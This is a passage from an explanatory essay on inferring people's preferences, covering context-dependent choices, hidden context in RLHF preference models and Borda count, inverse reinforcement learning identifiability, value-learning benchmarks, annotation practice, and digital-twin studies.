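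Another philosopher, James Dreier, proposed asking Maurice about a choice he can't actually face, between going mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. If Maurice's explanation is right, he should prefer to stay at home. An ordinary event could provide similar evidence. If Maurice has signed up for the mountains and a storm closes them, he can stay at home without being a coward, so he should be relieved.

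Mamou's reply to Dreier brings in Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. In her case it is Rome that needs splitting into two outcomes:

Rome, home not an option > mountaineering > home > Rome, home an option

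Mauricette would be disappointed if a storm closed the mountains. Her records are identical to Maurice's, so they can't show which outcome to split. Mamou concludes that decision theory has to start from what matters to the person and can't itself determine what that is.

For forecasting, a reasonable policy is to add a circumstance only if it also helps to predict other choices. Cowardice passes, because it implies that Maurice will accept a caving trip he dreads if the alternative is his sofa, and that he will happily stay at home if his doctor forbids him to climb. Politeness passes too, since it implies that Sen's guest will take the big apple if her host has already eaten. "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" fails, because it predicts only the choice it came from. This policy doesn't settle whether a person's preferences are rational, which is Broome's question. Someone could feel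 silly about documentaries for no good reason, but if she reliably felt that way, knowing it would still help to forecast her choices.

### What people learn from the context

Some reversals require neither a new outcome nor a change in taste, because people can learn something from the context. In a 1996 study by Christopher Hsee, people suggested salaries for applicants for a programming job that involved an unfamiliar language. One applicant had better grades but had written only 10 programs in the language, while the other had written 70. People who saw both applicants gave the higher salary to the one with 70 programs. But people who saw only the applicant with 10 programs suggested a higher salary than people who saw only the other applicant.

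Someone who sees only one applicant can't tell whether 10 programs is a lot. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie tested this explanation in 2014. One group saw one or both applicants and estimated how many programs a typical applicant had written. A second group received these estimates as background information, and each member evaluated just one applicant. The salaries they assigned showed the same reversal, so differences in belief were enough to produce it even when everyone saw only one applicant.

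Wording can be informative too. Speakers are more likely to mention a treatment's death rate if more patients die from it than from other treatments. A patient who hears "20 percent mortality" rather than "80 percent survival" therefore has some reason to worry more, even though the numbers are equivalent. People also tend to make the option they favour the default, so someone who accepts the default may be taking it as advice.

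This way of dealing with context has an important advantage over splitting outcomes, which is that people can apply what they learn in one setting to another. Once someone knows that 70 programs is a lot, she can use that fact when she hires someone else. This approach also makes testable predictions, since the context has to change people's beliefs by about as much as their choices require. But it works best for unfamiliar things. The woman who drinks coffee at work and tea at her mother's house already knows what both taste like, so she learns little about either from being at her mother's house.

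### Inconsistency within one environment

Giving a person a separate utility function for each environment and then combining them might not avoid these problems. Charlie Steiner, who works on AI alignment, has objected that people don't have coherent preferences even within a single environment. If a friend offers someone crisps or an apple and she asks for the apple, he can learn something about what she likes from her answer. But her answer doesn't show that her brain assigns a number to each snack, or that her other answers in the same kitchen would fit the same numbers.

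Steiner argues that using smaller environments only postpones the problem. A large utility function could be built from smaller ones, and those from still smaller ones, but at some point the researcher has to infer a utility function directly from a person's behaviour. If the person doesn't behave like a consistent maximiser at that level, the original problem remains and can't be solved by dividing the function further.

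The changed answers in the kidney studies don't prove him right on their own, since a utility function with some randomness can account for many of them. The reversals in Grether and Plott's experiment with gambles are better evidence because they mostly went in one direction. A defender of utility functions could say that choosing and pricing are separate contexts, each with its own function. But this is Herb's method again, and the defender still couldn't predict how the same people would rank the gambles.

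Steiner accepts that some researchers will respond by trying to get better at inferring utility functions, but he points out that they would first have to define "better". He prefers models of preferences that aren't utility functions. One example is query theory, which explains the price someone puts on a mug by the order in which she recalls her reasons, without assuming the mug has a fixed value to her.

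### When the past is part of what someone wants

In all the models with stocks, the past helps cause what a person wants now. The past can also be part of what she wants. People call both path dependence, but they have different consequences.

Minardi and Savochkin mention an example of the latter kind by the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, and she doesn't mind which of them gets it. But if her son had a treat yesterday, she wants her daughter to have this one. She wants to be fair, and yesterday's treat changes what is fair today without changing her tastes.

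A mistake about the past shows the difference. Someone who is bored of apples is still bored if she has forgotten what she ate last week. But if the mother wrongly remembers that her daughter had yesterday's treat, she will give today's to her son and fail to do what she wanted, so she would be grateful for a correction.

Ege Erdil has asked how far human values depend on how things came about, and uses home ownership as an example. On one common view of property, finding out who rightfully owns a house means tracing its whole history, since a single theft would affect every later sale. In practice people rely on a record, such as a land registry entry. Erdil worries that an AI system could learn to care about whose name is in the record, when the people it learned from cared about who rightfully owned the house.

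Suppose a woman wants to live in a house that is rightfully hers. In one version, her grandfather bought it honestly. In another, he forged the deed, and everybody who knew has died. The house, the registry and her memories are the same in both. She would choose to stay in either case, so we can predict her choice just by knowing what she believes about the house. But by her own standards, she has what she wants only if her grandfather bought the house honestly, and even a complete description of her current state couldn't show whether he did.

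## What goes wrong when a preference model leaves out context?

If a woman wants to live in a house that is rightfully hers, whether she gets what she wants depends on events that no record of her choices contains. Statistical models of preferences usually also leave out more ordinary things, such as whether the person choosing was tired, ill or with other people.

Companies use such models to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and say which is better. A preference model learns to predict their choices, and the company then trains the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly.

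### Fitting scores to choices

Most of these models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives every option a score u and turns the scores into a probability:

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

This is the rule from the kidney studies in another form, except that the scores need not come from a fixed list of features. If coffee scores 1 and tea scores 0, the formula predicts that a person will choose coffee 73 percent of the time.

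A computer fits the model by finding the scores that make people's choices most probable under the formula. If someone chose coffee over tea on 60 of 100 occasions, the best-fitting gap between the two drinks' scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. For chatbots, a neural network calculates each answer's score from its text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

With three or more options, the formula is more restrictive. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at the same odds, the formula requires A to beat C at 9 to 4. Real choices may not fit this pattern. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines which patterns of choice the formula can represent. When the formula can't represent a pattern exactly, the fitted scores are a compromise.

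### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what kind of compromise this is when the data have hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the model's inputs. It could be the day of the week, who made the choice, or which instructions they had. They proved that, with unlimited data, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, the average chance of beating the alternatives:

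BC(a) = average of P(a over b) across all the other options b

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If the model predicts that an option wins half of its comparisons, but the option actually wins 60 percent, raising its score a little would improve the fit. At the best fit, therefore, every option's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Options with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank the options by how often they win.

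The theorem assumes that each option can have any score and that people compare all pairs equally often. In practice, a network scores millions of answers after training on few or no comparisons of each, so the theorem describes a tendency, not an exact result.

Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea by 1 unit of utility on 60 percent of afternoons. On the other 40 percent, she has an upset stomach and prefers tea by 10 units. If the data show only what she drank, a preference model ranks coffee first because she chose it more often. But tea is worth 3.4 units more to her on average (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1).

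If her stomach had made her prefer tea by only 1 unit, she would have ordered the same drinks, but coffee would have been worth 0.2 units more than tea on average. Nobody could tell from her orders which case was true. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility, no matter how many comparisons it has.

The forecast that she will order coffee 60 percent of the time is accurate as long as she is ill on 40 percent of afternoons. If she is ill on 90 percent of them one month, she will order coffee only 10 percent of the time. So a model that leaves out context depends on the mix of situations in its data.

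The hidden context can also be a person's identity. In an invented example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A model fitted to everyone's feedback ranks answers about the grants low. This saves most users a little time but may deprive poorer students of the chance to get a degree.

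### How a third option changes the order

Now suppose a canteen serves curry, pasta and salad. On the 60 percent of days when the weather is cool, a customer ranks curry first, then pasta, then salad. On hot days she ranks pasta first, then salad, then curry. If the data contain only curry and pasta, curry wins 60 percent of the time and the model ranks it first. Once the data include salad, the win rates are:

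| Dish | Against curry | Against pasta | Against salad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pasta | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Salad | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model now ranks pasta first. Its best-fitting scores imply that the customer would choose pasta over curry 58 percent of the time, though she does so 40 percent of the time. With the subscriptions to The Economist, an extra option changed what people chose. Here the customer's choices between curry and pasta are the same as before, and only the model's ranking of the two dishes has changed.

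Curry also beats each of the other dishes in a direct contest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can fail to choose such an option. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which a third answer that is nobody's favourite reverses the order of two others. The example concerns direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate preference model, so the problem can occur even without that model.

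The order also depends on which options the data collectors happen to show. If curry and pasta appear equally often, pasta leads only when salad makes up more than a fifth of the dishes in the comparisons. Near-copies have a similar effect. With ten almost identical salads on the list, pasta's average win rate would rise to about 95 percent, while curry's would stay at 60. Halpern and colleagues explain that this is a practical concern with chatbots, which tend to produce many slightly reworded versions of the same answer.

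Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the model. This amounts to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win. Curry wins two and pasta wins one, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning reverses the ranking and puts curry first again.

People who know how the model works could also exploit it. If everyone who ranked curry first pretended to prefer salad to pasta, pasta's average would fall to 40 percent and curry would win.

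A model can still rank options correctly when context is hidden. The customer prefers pasta to salad in any weather, so the model ranks them correctly. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) includes a proof that the model ranks a pair correctly whenever the preference between the two options is the same in every hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the model's ranking matches average utility if the context shifts each option's utility independently and with the same distribution. An upset stomach doesn't meet this condition, because it makes coffee much worse and may hardly affect tea.

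### Estimating a range of utilities

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to estimate a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single score. In one version, each option has an average utility μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much its utility varies with the hidden context:

P(a over b) = Φ[(μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)]

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If a's average utility is 1 higher than b's, a is preferred 92 percent of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64 percent when both are 2. The second version divides the probability among a list of evenly spaced utilities.

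They also calculate what share of the variation in utility comes from the options themselves:

r² = Var(μ) / [Var(μ) + average σ²]

A low r² suggests that something outside the data has a large effect. Researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers collected by the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. With the first version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when the researchers combined the two sets without labelling which comparisons came from which.

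They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model fitted to the combined data did this for 25 percent of the prompts. The second version of the new method did it for 32 percent when it scored answers by their average, but only 13 percent when it scored each answer by roughly the worst 1 percent of its distribution. With the latter scoring, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from penalizing answers that some people might consider terrible, which was possible because the model estimated a distribution of scores for each answer.

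The canteen example shows the method's limits. The customer's choices fit a model in which pasta is always worth 2 and salad 1, while curry is worth 3 on 60 percent of days and 0 on the rest. The model correctly suggests that something affects how she ranks curry. But curry could also be worth 10 on the days she ranks it first. The comparisons would be the same, but curry's average value would rise from 1.8 to 6, well above pasta's 2. The model also doesn't identify the weather as the cause, so it can't predict what she will eat tomorrow.

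The method might also attribute the change in her preferences to the wrong dish. Perhaps her liking for curry never changes, and hot weather increases her liking for pasta and salad together. The method can't represent this explanation because it assumes each option's utility varies independently.

A wide distribution also doesn't show why people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when disagreement reflects lasting differences and when it comes from people who had no real preference but had to pick something. Comparing two options at a time may not be enough to tell. Suppose each of three options beats each of the others exactly half the time. Half the people might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Or half might rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B. Complete rankings would distinguish these cases, because B is always in the middle in the first and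 C is in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, in general, researchers need rankings of at least three options to identify such hidden groups.

### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose an observer knew what a woman would choose in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even this would not reveal what she wants. They divide behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only her actions, and for any reward function there is some planner that would produce those same actions.

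For example, at least four explanations fit someone who drinks coffee at work and tea at her mother's house:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Coffee at work and tea at her mother's | She always gets what she wants |
| Coffee in both places | Habit leads her to the wrong drink at her mother's |
| Tea at work and coffee at her mother's | She always picks the opposite of what she wants |
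| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine |

The third explanation is absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. The third explanation is hardly more complicated than the first by this measure, since it just reverses both parts. The fourth is among the simplest, because it only needs a description of what she does. The second is what a friend might say, but it needs extra detail about when and how strongly habit misleads her.

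The claim that sensible explanations are more complicated is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. They support it by pointing out how much detail about real biases a sensible explanation would have to include. For instance, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. But they would already need to know which explanation was sensible.

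Which explanation is right matters to someone who wants to help her, who should bring coffee to her mother's house if the second is right but not if the first is. It also matters to a forecaster who has seen her in only two places. The second explanation suggests that she will order coffee in a café where she has no habits, while the first gives no basis for predicting her order. It wouldn't matter for forecasting if the observer already knew what she would do everywhere.

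Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions. More specific assumptions let us infer more about what people want. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes a particular model of choice with two systems of thinking. It shows that, under this model, someone's choices among two and three options are enough to recover her ranking and predict her choices from any larger menu. But the prediction is only as good as the model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far people's behaviour can depart from several standard models before the models lead to wrong conclusions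 about what people want.

### Watching someone in several environments

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, and behaviour in one environment is rarely enough to identify it. A mouse that always turns left in a maze may want the cheese on the left or may be avoiding a bright light on the right. An experimenter can find out which by moving the light.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much such experiments can reveal. Some ambiguity always remains, but it is harmless. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They proved that an observer who can freely decide where each action leads needs only a small number of environments to remove all other ambiguity. But their proof assumes that the mouse always acts in its own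 best interests and wants the same things in every maze. If it can make mistakes, more mazes may not help, because any set of wants, combined with a suitable planner, can explain its behaviour in all of them.

Observers usually can't design the environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test of whether two existing environments are enough to determine a person's rewards up to a constant. If a woman walks to a café every day, she may enjoy the coffee or the walk, and the observer can shift some of the reward from one to the other without changing what she should do. In an environment with 50 possible situations, these shifts let the observer choose 50 numbers freely. Two environments together leave 100 unknowns, so her behaviour has to provide 99 independent equations, which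 is possible only if the same actions lead to sufficiently different results in the two environments.

This test also assumes that her wants are the same in both environments and that she chooses nearly optimally, with a particular kind of randomness. Even then, Rolland and colleagues show that no number of environments is enough if the situation includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. Suppose the woman enjoys every sunny day, whatever she does with it. Her enjoyment doesn't favour any action over another, so an observer can't infer it from her behaviour and could misjudge whether she would move to a sunnier country.

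Some forecasts don't require the complete reward function. For example, her enjoyment of sunshine makes no difference to which café she chooses in a new town. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which an observer can work out the best behaviour in a new environment without knowing all the rewards. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another proof that this is possible when actions have different enough consequences across the observed environments.

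Small errors in a preference model's assumptions can lead to poor results. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers people who want the same things but differ in how far ahead they plan. In a toy example with two such people, the researchers could find rewards that fitted the behaviour perfectly whatever planning horizons they assumed, but about 40 percent of these rewards performed poorly on new tasks.

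The assumption that people want the same things everywhere is the hardest to accept here. If shard theory is right, different values are active in different places, so watching a woman at her mother's house might give evidence about a value that has no effect at work. A reward function that covers only drinks can't fit her choices in both places. If it instead treats each drink in each place as a separate outcome, it has the emptiness problem again and predicts nothing about the café.

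Between these extremes, Rolland and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of a few known features. Fewer features make the rewards easier to identify. If her choices depend only on caffeine, freshness and whether she is drinking with her mother, her choices in the two places may be enough to predict what she will order in the café. But if her choices also depend on how she slept, and sleep isn't one of the listed features, sleep is hidden context again.

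### Surface features and deeper values

Even when the data include everything relevant, two features may always occur together, so the choices don't reveal which one matters to the person. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment. These doctors all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has learned only from these choices might recommend another family doctor who doesn't explain the treatment.

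To test how language models handle this, the researchers combined 11 values, such as justice, tradition and not harming others, with superficial features such as formal or informal language. Each model read 5 to 40 choices that one imaginary user had made between AI assistants. In one set, the user always chose an assistant that avoided harm and adapted to its users over one that corrected past errors and always worked the same way. The researchers then swapped the superficial features, so that the assistant that avoided harm never adapted and the one that corrected past errors did, and asked the model which one the user would choose.

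Nine language models followed the value in only 30 percent of about 105,000 trials and the superficial feature in the rest. The individual models ranged from 23 to 40 percent, all below the 50 percent that guessing would give. They did no better with 40 examples than with 5, which makes sense because every example had the same ambiguity. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25 percent, and telling them to go by the deeper value raised it to only 33 percent.

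The models followed tradition in 51 percent of trials and universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, in 42 percent.

A low score doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake, because the earlier choices support both answers equally well. Some people do care more about how an assistant talks to them than about its principles, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always reasonable. They checked their material with human participants, who predicted the intended choice 91 percent of the time. But those participants had been told which value the user held, so the check doesn't show what people would have inferred from the examples alone.

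The experiment therefore shows which way the models lean when the evidence is ambiguous. The results with an instruction to follow the deeper value are more informative, because the instruction removed the doubt about what the researchers wanted and the models still mostly followed the superficial feature. They did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so these percentages may not apply to current systems.

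The researchers point out that the perfect correlation was artificial. Real data usually contains a few exceptions, and these are especially informative. A single visit to a heart specialist who explained everything well would help an assistant more than ten more visits to family doctors.

### What annotators' records leave out

Annotators compare chatbot answers for a living. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that common annotation practice removes the situation in which a value applies. The record shows which answer an annotator chose, but not what was going on in her life, how she understood the request or why she chose it.

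They argue that situations affect values in three ways. People may understand a value differently, disagree about its importance, or need to do different things to live up to it. As an example of the third, suppose fairness means doing the most for those who are worst off. A bank may then need to avoid lending to people who can't repay, because debt would make them poorer. A hospital may need to accept more false alarms so that it misses fewer illnesses. A model that learned to be cautious about approving loans would be wrong to apply the same caution to flagging possible illness.

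Arzberger and colleagues give another example, in which an annotator under severe stress compares two answers about coping with stress. One gives practical advice and the other offers sympathy. She chooses sympathy because she needs it that day, and the model learns that sympathy is better in general. They worry that the chatbot will then offer too much sympathy and too little advice.

The Borda theorem suggests that the opposite problem may be more common. Suppose stressed annotators always choose sympathy, the others always choose advice, and 10 percent are stressed. With only these two answers to compare, the model ranks advice first. The chatbot then gives practical advice to everyone, including the stressed people who most need sympathy. Sympathy would come first only if more than half of the choices came from stressed annotators. How well the ranking serves users depends on how the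 annotators' situations as a group differ from the users'. Annotators are usually at work, judging quickly and imagining someone else's problem. Adding more annotators in the same position would not correct for that.

Arzberger and colleagues propose "situated annotation", recording the situation and the relevant values along with each judgement. If the data included whether each person was stressed, a model could learn one ranking for stressed people and another for everyone else. They offer this as a direction for research and have not tested it. They acknowledge that a situation has an almost unlimited number of features, so someone still has to decide which to record. Each added feature also leaves fewer comparisons per combination of features. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are over a million combinations, most of which would have no data.

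They also want to collect this information from users after a chatbot's release, since developers can't anticipate every situation in which people will use it. A user under stress can say whether she wanted sympathy, whereas an annotator often has to imagine her situation.

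## How much of a person's history does a model need?

If a model learns that an annotator chose sympathy while under stress, that tells it something about stressed people but little about how this annotator responds to stress. Researchers have tried giving language models much more information about one person, including her demographics, life story, past answers or purchases, and an explicit statement of her current preferences.

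### A two-hour interview

In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each spent about two hours telling an automated interviewer about their childhood, education, family, work and views on society. They then took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family life. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Park, Zou and colleagues gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer as that person would (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024). For comparison, they also tested the model with only demographic facts, such as age, gender and race, in place of the transcript.

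According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes ways of testing AI copies of people, the original 2024 results were about 85 percent for interviews and 70 percent for demographics. These are relative figures, which allow for the fact that people don't always give the same answer twice:

relative accuracy = share of answers the model gets right / share the person repeats two weeks later

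Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These are the results for 150 survey questions:

| Information about the person | Correct answers | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
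| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Relative accuracy looks high partly because many questions have a popular answer. Someone who knew nothing about a participant could reach 75 percent by always choosing the most common answer, and knowing the participant's demographics added only one point. The interview closed half the gap between this baseline's accuracy and participants' own consistency (10.1 of 20.2 points). The interview and survey answers together closed two thirds of it.

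A model can predict a person's answers more reliably than the person repeats them. If a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time, two of her answers will agree 82 percent of the time. A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90 percent of the time.

In an exploratory test, the team deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 words on average. Accuracy fell only to 67.1 percent, so a fifth of the interview kept about three quarters of the full transcript's advantage over predicting the most common answer. With a bullet-point summary instead of the transcript, accuracy was 68.7 percent, which suggests that the model relied mostly on what people said rather than how they said it. But a random fifth of a long conversation probably still touches on most of its subjects, so the test doesn't show that a 24-minute interview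 would have worked as well.

The interview predicted a person's answers no better than her answers to other survey questions did, and those mostly describe her present views and circumstances. The transcripts also contained a lot about the present. They stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. So a long conversation about a person's life helps predict her answers, but the past events in it may not be why.

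None of this information improved predictions in the games, where participants made decisions such as how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 with the interview. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice also gave an error of 0.28, while participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them under particular incentives. This would fit the evidence from Bowles and Polanía-Reyes that offering a bonus can weaken a generous motive.

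Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations. The transcripts are not public, so outsiders cannot easily check the interview results.

### Answers to 500 questions

A digital twin is a model that tries to answer as one particular person would. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for building such twins, with the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions on topics including their demographics, personality, abilities and economic preferences. Each participant spent about two and a half hours answering them. The team held back some of the answers, mostly from classic experiments on biased judgement, and tested whether the twins could predict them.

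Accuracy here is one minus the gap between the predicted and actual answers, with the gap measured as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 5/6, or 83 percent. When participants answered the same questions again at least two weeks later, they scored 82 percent against their own earlier answers. The twins scored about 72 percent, which is 88 percent of the participants' own score.

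In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared people's answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which shows whether the people who gave higher answers had twins who did too.

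| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

By the first measure, the 500 answers added almost nothing to demographics. But this kind of accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes between people. Suppose Maria answers 3 on a seven-point scale and Joan answers 5. A model that predicts 4 for both is 83 percent accurate for each, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

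The correlations show that the full record contains a little information about individuals. Squaring them shows that the twins capture about 4 percent of the variation between people when given the full record and 2 percent when given demographics. Noise in people's answers explains some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it. If only 60 percent of the variation in an answer were stable, a perfect twin could still reach a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77.

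Park and colleagues originally reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated them differently, by comparing each person's answers with the model's across many questions. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with "I love my family" than with "I enjoy queuing", so a model can do well on that measure without any information about the individual.

The rerun of the interview study provides better evidence that a model can capture individual detail. With demographics alone, the model's answers matched those of a model with no personal information 75 percent of the time and the actual person's 61 percent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, the figures were 64 and 73 percent. The rerun used a newer model and richer information than the twins did. Its questions were also closer to what participants had talked about, whereas many of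 Peng's studies covered new topics. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites another discouraging result, in which giving a chatbot a person's profile did not improve its predictions of individual behaviour on a large set of tests.

### Three years of shopping

*BehaviorMem* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used records of behaviour rather than survey answers, drawing on more than three years of logs from 1,194 customers of the Chinese shopping site Taobao. A language model was given information about a customer's past visits and a list of product categories, and had to pick the ones the customer would show real interest in next, for instance by buying or saving something. The right categories made up a quarter of each list, so guessing would find 25 percent of them.

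Given a customer's recent visits, the better of two models found 69 percent of the right categories in areas where she often shopped and 48 percent in areas where she had browsed little or not at all. A simple ranking of categories by how much and how recently she had looked at them did nearly as well, with 65 and 44 percent. The team's own method, in which a language model infers the customer's needs and characteristics from what she looked at, scored 65 and 48 percent. It beat the raw record clearly only in areas she had never visited, by 45 percent to 42.

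The simple ranking summarizes a long history, like the stocks in Becker and Murphy's model, and keeps most of the predictive power. But neither the ranking nor the log shows why a person wanted something. For example, a woman might have bought a pram for her own baby or for a friend who is expecting one.

### Six months of conversation

A record of past choices can mislead once a preference has changed. Li and colleagues, whose survey measured how people's ratings shift around life events, built HorizonBench to test whether language models detect such changes. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations with an assistant. One history is about as long as a 400-page book.

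One of these users runs a restaurant. In September, after a breakup, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories and images. The restaurant then has a fire and wins an award, and the software that generates her history changes her preference to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The model must choose among five replies: a story, a three-step plan, questions to reflect on, quick tips, or sympathy. The correct choice is the plan, since the story matches her earlier preference.

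The benchmark assumes that history matters only through the user's current state. If r is a reply, x is the conversation so far and u(t) is the user's set of preferences at time t, the worth of the reply to her is

R(x, r; u(t))

The formula uses nothing else from her past, so her current preferences are a sufficient state by definition. The software sets these preferences first and then writes conversations to match, so the researchers always know the right answer. For the same reason, the benchmark can't show whether real people's preferences work this way.

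Li and colleagues tested 25 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of the questions correctly, the average was 26 percent, and ten models did worse than the 20 percent expected from guessing. The scores are low largely because of how the team chose the questions. They showed each candidate question to five models without the history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. Fewer than one in ten passed. This removed questions with an obvious answer, but it also favoured questions whose correct answer a language model is unlikely to choose. When the team also kept questions that only three or four of the five models got wrong, average accuracy rose by 12 points.

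All 25 models did worse when the preference had changed, but only by 2.7 points on average. When they chose a wrong reply, they chose the outdated one 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if their mistakes were spread evenly. The models also did badly on preferences that had stayed the same, so outdated preferences explain only a small part of the low scores.

An experiment with 200 of the questions tested how well models interpret the evidence when they don't have to find it first. Two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, read only the conversations that revealed the old preference, described the life event or expressed the new preference. In another version, the user also stated the change in one sentence.

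| What the model read before the final conversation | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing everything irrelevant from the history did not help, so its length was not the main problem. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. A paraphrase that avoided the words for the new preference worked about as well, so the models probably were not just matching words.

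A check on 60 questions suggests that most of the new preferences followed from the life events. People who read the user's messages about the event chose the intended new preference from five possibilities 85 percent of the time. They had an easier task than the models, because they knew which preference to consider and what it had been before.

Even with the change stated, GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong. In a separate check, it correctly named the preference behind a single reply 82 percent of the time, so it could usually identify what each reply was like. Perhaps it identified that the user wanted a plan but still chose the kind of reply it would normally give. The old conversations may also have affected its choices. Every version with the added sentence included them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would do with the current preference alone.

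### Which memories are worth looking up?

Assistants often handle long histories by searching for passages that resemble the current request. On HorizonBench, this lowered accuracy for all five models tested. One method, which searches for shared words, found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of the questions, compared with 22.1 percent expected from picking passages at random. A message about a life event may not mention the preference it affects, as when someone writes about a kitchen fire but not about how they like to receive encouragement.

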